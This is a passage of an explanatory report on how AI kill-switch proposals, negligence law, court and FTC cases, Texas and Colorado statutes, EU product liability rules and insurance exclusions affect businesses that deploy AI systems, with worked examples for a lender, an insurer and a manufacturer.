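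California may move sooner. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived the kill-switch idea from a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists independent testing of models and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

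According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The shutdown demonstration may matter most, since Knight's unenforced limit shows that a control nobody has tried is of little use. These measures still need legislation, which the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue.

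The UK government has rejected a proposal from members of both houses of Parliament for an emergency power to switch off dangerous AI models. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, reports the Cabinet Office's reply that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". Blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly thinks that switching off Britain's own access would not protect it from superintelligent systems built in America.

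These objections are strong if the danger comes from abroad, but weaker if it comes from British businesses' own use of a model. If a fault made agents at many companies send payments to the wrong accounts, for example, blocking the model in Britain would stop much of the harm. The government has since sought other powers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that an October amendment to a cybersecurity bill would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems.

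All of these plans are harder to apply to models with downloadable weights, because a company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (2026), an opinion piece in TechRadar, argues instead for containment, meaning limits on what a system can reach. Containment is more useful to a deployer than a kill switch, because the deployer can restrict an agent's permissions today whatever legislators decide. But containment can fail, as it did at Hugging Face, so a business still needs a way to turn the system off.

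### When somebody else switches the model off

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that, under the AI Kill Switch Act, a business could lose a model it relies on through no fault of its own. The bill would require the provider to tell users about a shutdown order as soon as practicable, but it does not guarantee them any warning. The provider would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, so a mistaken order could last a week, or longer if the provider had to go to court.

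Government orders are also the least likely cause of a shutdown. Providers have technical failures, withdraw old models and go out of business. A ChatGPT outage on 10 June 2025 lasted more than ten hours for some users. The same plan can cover all these events, since the insurer's customers will still have questions about burst pipes whatever the cause.

The business first needs to know which model each part of its work depends on. Its inventory should name the underlying model as well as the product, because two products from different suppliers may use the same model and fail together. If the insurer's main and backup assistants run on the same model, the backup will not help when that model fails. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a call for British firms to rely less on foreign technology. Using a British supplier would help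 only if its product did not run on an American model.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department would consider requiring providers to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version may be the easiest replacement, but it could have the same fault that led to the shutdown. The insurer should have a second model ready and test it on the same questions as the first, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

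People can take over some of the work, depending on how many the business has. Suppose the lender has five loan officers who each spend eight hours a day on applications. At ten minutes per file, they can decide 240 of the 500 applications that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 260 a day. After ten working days, 2,600 people would be waiting. By about the fourth week, new applicants in the US would wait longer than the 30-day legal limit.

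A scorecard would be a better fallback for the lender. It runs on the lender's own computers, so no provider can switch it off. Even if it added two or three errors a day, avoiding the backlog would be well worth it. The lender would have to build and test it beforehand, and keep it up to date while the main model was working.

The manufacturer could have clerks match invoices to orders again, as long as they still know how and can open the records without the agent. It should ask suppliers which payments are urgent, and check the agent's unfinished tasks before paying anything by hand.

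The business's contract should let it export its instructions, logs and data, and stop paying for a model it can't use. The business should also practise working without the system. The manufacturer could turn its agent off one afternoon every three months and see whether the clerks can pay that day's invoices. This would expose problems, such as clerks being unable to find the supplier list, before a real shutdown.

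## Does following a checklist protect a business from liability?

Following a checklist helps a business show that it took care, but it is rarely a complete defence. A court can find that a whole industry's precautions were too weak, and some laws hold a business liable however careful it was. A checklist can even count against a business that records a warning and then does nothing about it. Texas law gives businesses some credit for following a recognised framework. Colorado enacted a similar provision but repealed it before it took effect.

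### How courts judge care

In a negligence case, the court asks whether the business was as careful as a reasonable business would have been. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. A business should take a precaution if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

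*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so in practice *P* is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose the lender has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a $50,000 test would cut that chance to 2%. The test would reduce the expected loss from $100,000 to $20,000. That $80,000 reduction is more than the test costs, so a reasonable lender would run it. A second $50,000 test that cut the chance from 2% to 1% would reduce the expected loss by only $10,000, so the lender could reasonably skip it.

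The same reasoning applies to human review. Having officers check every decision cost the lender about $1,500 for each error avoided. Checking only the 1,500 applications nearest the cut-off costs about $5,000 in officers' time and avoids 58 errors, or about $86 per error. A lender could defend not checking every small loan, but would struggle to defend doing no review. The loss in the formula includes harm to applicants, which the lender's accounts don't show.

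Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, and nobody knows the exact probability that an opaque system will fail. US courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a refused applicant is more likely to sue under discrimination or credit law. The formula is still a sensible way to decide which precautions are worth their cost.

A business can't always defend itself by pointing out that its competitors do no better. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a radio was cheap and useful. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

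Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, so a business that follows a well-known framework is better placed than one that ignores it. But few of the checklists mention counterfactual tests or automatic stops. A cap on an agent's hourly payments, like a tug's radio, costs almost nothing and can prevent a large loss. A court could find a business negligent for omitting the cap even if no checklist included it.

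### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. According to another page on the airline's website, customers could not claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto, and Air Canada refused a refund.

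In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, decided that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the discounted fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another. An insurer whose assistant wrongly promises cover for a burst pipe should therefore not count on a correct policy document to excuse it.

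The decision does not bind other courts or establish how much testing would have been enough. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, or produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. An airline with records of 1,000 test questions and the corrections it had made could at least have argued that it took reasonable care.

### Workday's hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants for them. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, the court partly wanted to avoid a loophole in liability. Without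 the agency theory, an employer could hand its screening to a software company that discrimination law did not reach.

In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a collective age discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that this let Mobley notify other applicants and invite them to join, and that Workday could present its own evidence later. In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage older people. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The California court nevertheless refused to dismiss the case. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing concludes that the court's order of 6 March changed little.

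Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, explain that the court ruled again in June and let claims under California law proceed even for people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere, because the applicants allege that Workday ran the screening from its California headquarters. The court also accepted that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. It dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and a theory based on Workday's own hiring. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

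The employers are not defendants, but they could be in a future case. Under the main US law on employment discrimination, if applicants show that a screening tool disadvantages one group, the employer must prove that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have worked. A certificate for good management would not prove either point, so the employer would need evidence that the tool's scores predict job performance and a record of the alternatives it tested.

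President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to stop bringing cases based on unequal effects. The order did not change the statutes, so private claims such as Mobley's can continue.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Between 2012 and 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of theft. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in 2023 that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Over five days, one photograph triggered more than 900 alerts in more than 130 stores across the country. No one could have visited all those stores in that time, so a simple limit on alerts per photograph would have exposed the fault.

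Rite Aid settled without accepting the allegations. The FTC's order banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and set conditions for any other automated biometric surveillance. Many of these conditions resemble items on the checklists.

| Practice | What the FTC said Rite Aid failed to do | What the order requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Consider the harm from false matches, including differences by race and sex | Written assessment before use and every year |
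| Testing | Check the system's accuracy before using it | Tests in conditions like those of real use |
| Supervision | Train staff properly to deal with false matches | Training for the people who operate the system |
| Monitoring | Track how often matches were wrong | Regular monitoring and investigation of complaints |
| Stopping | Deal with known sources of error | End use if Rite Aid can't control the risks |

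The order applies only to Rite Aid, and no court ruled on the allegations. But it indicates what the FTC considered reasonable at the time, including a duty to stop using a system, which many checklists leave vague. According to the FTC, one of Rite Aid's supplier contracts expressly disclaimed any warranty that the technology was accurate. A buyer that signs such a contract has good reason to run its own tests rather than rely on the supplier.

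### Texas and Colorado

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, bans certain deliberate misuses of AI, including deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A business has a defence if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing or following state agencies' guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the business substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats all four routes as protection for "self-discovery". A lender that finds a violation by testing therefore doesn't need to follow NIST's profile to use the defence.

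To use the internal review route, the lender would need dated records of how it found the violation and which framework it was following. After a consumer complaint, the Texas attorney general can also demand the lender's performance measures, the system's known limitations, and a description of how the lender monitors it. The law presumes that a business used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise, and gives it 60 days to correct a violation. Penalties start at $10,000 for each violation that a business could have corrected but didn't, and range from $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that it can't correct.

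The Texas defence has limited value. The Texas law requires intent to discriminate, which unequal results alone do not prove, so a well-meaning lender whose model refuses too many people from one group probably hasn't broken it and wouldn't need the defence. The applicants could still sue under federal law, where the defence would not help.

The Colorado General Assembly originally planned to go further. Its *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required businesses to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. The act would have presumed that deployers took such care if they met requirements such as running a risk management programme, assessing the system's impact and reviewing the system every year. It would also have given a defence to businesses that followed a recognised framework and took steps to find and correct violations.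 Legislators postponed the act's start date from February to June 2026, then repealed it in May 2026.

Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new act drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, leaving mainly duties to inform people and keep records. The act also removes the framework defence and states twice that complying with the act is no defence to breaking another law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) still expects businesses to use frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care, but a court would now weigh their use like any other evidence.

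In a discrimination case, the act divides fault between the developer and the deployer. If a court awarded an applicant $100,000 and found the lender 70% at fault, the lender's share would be $70,000. But the developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. A lender that bought a model for small personal loans and used it for car loans without the developer's agreement could bear the whole loss.

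The act also voids most contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. So the lender can't rely on its provider's promise to cover claims about the lender's own discrimination, although the act lets it buy insurance against them.

Colorado also gives refused applicants a right to human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than default to the system's answer. A loan officer who sees only the score would not qualify. To prove compliance, the lender should keep the evidence each officer saw as well as the officer's signature. It must keep its compliance records for at least three years.

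It is uncertain when enforcement will begin. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged Colorado's AI legislation in court, and LawFuel reports that enforcement of the new act is stayed until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block it. The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind future decisions. A lender would be unwise to rely on either the stay or the promise, because the act still takes effect in January.

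### The EU's product liability rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

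An injured person can sue the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component, or a business that substantially modified the product outside the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. In some cases a warehouse and delivery company, a retailer or an online marketplace may be liable. A business that only uses an AI system is not on the list, but one that sells it under its own name counts as a manufacturer.

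The directive allows only individuals to claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and it excludes property or data used solely for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, or discrimination by itself. The refused loan applicant therefore has no claim under it, and neither does a company whose payment agent sends money to the wrong supplier.

Suppose a manufacturer sells home heaters controlled by another company's AI software, and one of them sets fire to a kitchen. The owner normally has to prove that the heater was defective and that the defect caused the fire. If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the heater was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the heater didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such fires, or obviously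 malfunctioned in normal use.

Another presumption deals directly with opacity. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if two conditions hold:

- technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the owner to prove the point, even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence;
- she shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

The directive's preamble cites machine learning as an example of such complexity and says the owner need not explain how the AI system works. She might show that the fire began while the software was raising the temperature and that two other owners had reported the same fault. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption with test results and logs. If it can't explain its own software, the opacity now weakens the manufacturer's case instead of the owner's.

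Deployers face fewer new risks because the EU abandoned the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal aimed partly at them. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have made it easier to prove that a business's negligence in using AI had caused harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims against deployers therefore still depend on each country's law.

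### When records hurt

Suppose the lender runs a counterfactual test in March and finds that its model favours group A names. The reviewer recommends a fix, but nobody acts. In October a rejected applicant sues, and her lawyers obtain the reviewer's report. The lender can no longer argue that it didn't know about the problem, and has to explain why it kept using the model for seven months.

In many US cases, a court can add punitive damages if a business consciously ignored a serious risk. In Colorado, a business that knowingly violates the new act can lose the 60-day period to correct the violation. An ordinary email can establish that a business knew of a problem. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem. A customer who received the same false answer a month later would have had a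 stronger case than Moffatt.

Avoiding tests in order to avoid knowledge is risky, since the FTC criticised Rite Aid for failing to test. Having lawyers commission the review protects their advice but doesn't make the underlying facts secret. The lender should instead respond to every recorded warning with a recorded decision that includes a name, a date and a reason. After the March test, for example, it might send every refusal to a loan officer within a week, then repeat the test on the provider's corrected version.

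Doing nothing is sometimes reasonable, because a fix can cost more than the harm it would prevent. But writing down that calculation is risky. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the legal economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors often punished companies for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. The reaction may be weaker when the harm is financial. The lender should still count applicants' losses in full, because a memo that mentions only its own savings would look bad to almost any jury.

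### Insurers' exclusions

Many businesses have had what insurers call silent cover for AI, where their policies neither mention nor exclude it, but that is changing. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover injury, property damage and harms such as libel. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions. One excludes all of these harms when they arise out of generative AI, another excludes only the libel-type harms, and the third excludes injury and damage from products and completed work.

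In July, nobody knew how many insurers would use these exclusions. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November they were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders had not checked whether their policies had one.

The wording of the new exclusions is open to dispute. Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers systems trained on data that can "create content or responses". A chat assistant clearly qualifies, but lawyers could dispute whether a credit score is a response. They could also dispute whether a harm arose out of AI. If an employee uses a chat assistant to draft safety instructions and misses a dangerous mistake, a customer's resulting injury arises partly from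 the software and partly from the employee's careless checking. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the exclusions, and no leading court decision has settled how to read them.

The lender faces a greater risk from an exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies. A general liability policy would probably not cover a wrongful refusal anyway, because it causes no physical injury, but a professional policy might. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to almost any use of AI, and even to failing to notice that a third party's content came from AI.

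Jones Day (2026) suggests that other policies may still apply, since cyber or property insurance could cover business lost through an AI failure, and directors' policies could cover claims that a company exaggerated its AI's abilities. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover, while American insurers are concentrating on excluding it.

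Insurers have no standard list of what a business must show to get cover. Rosanes (2026), in *Why AI risk management starts with a written policy*, reports a risk expert's advice to start with a written AI policy. An insurer may also want the inventory of systems, test results, supplier contracts and evidence of human review. A business that follows a checklist will already have most of these. Armilla, a specialist insurer that began offering AI cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses the model itself before insuring it and covers losses if the model later performs worse than expected.

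A business's answers on an insurance application have to be true. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a customer's cyber policy, saying the customer had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication. The two sides then agreed to cancel the policy. A lender that tells its insurer a person reviews every refusal, when officers check only 50 of the day's 500 decisions, could lose its cover when it needs to make a claim.
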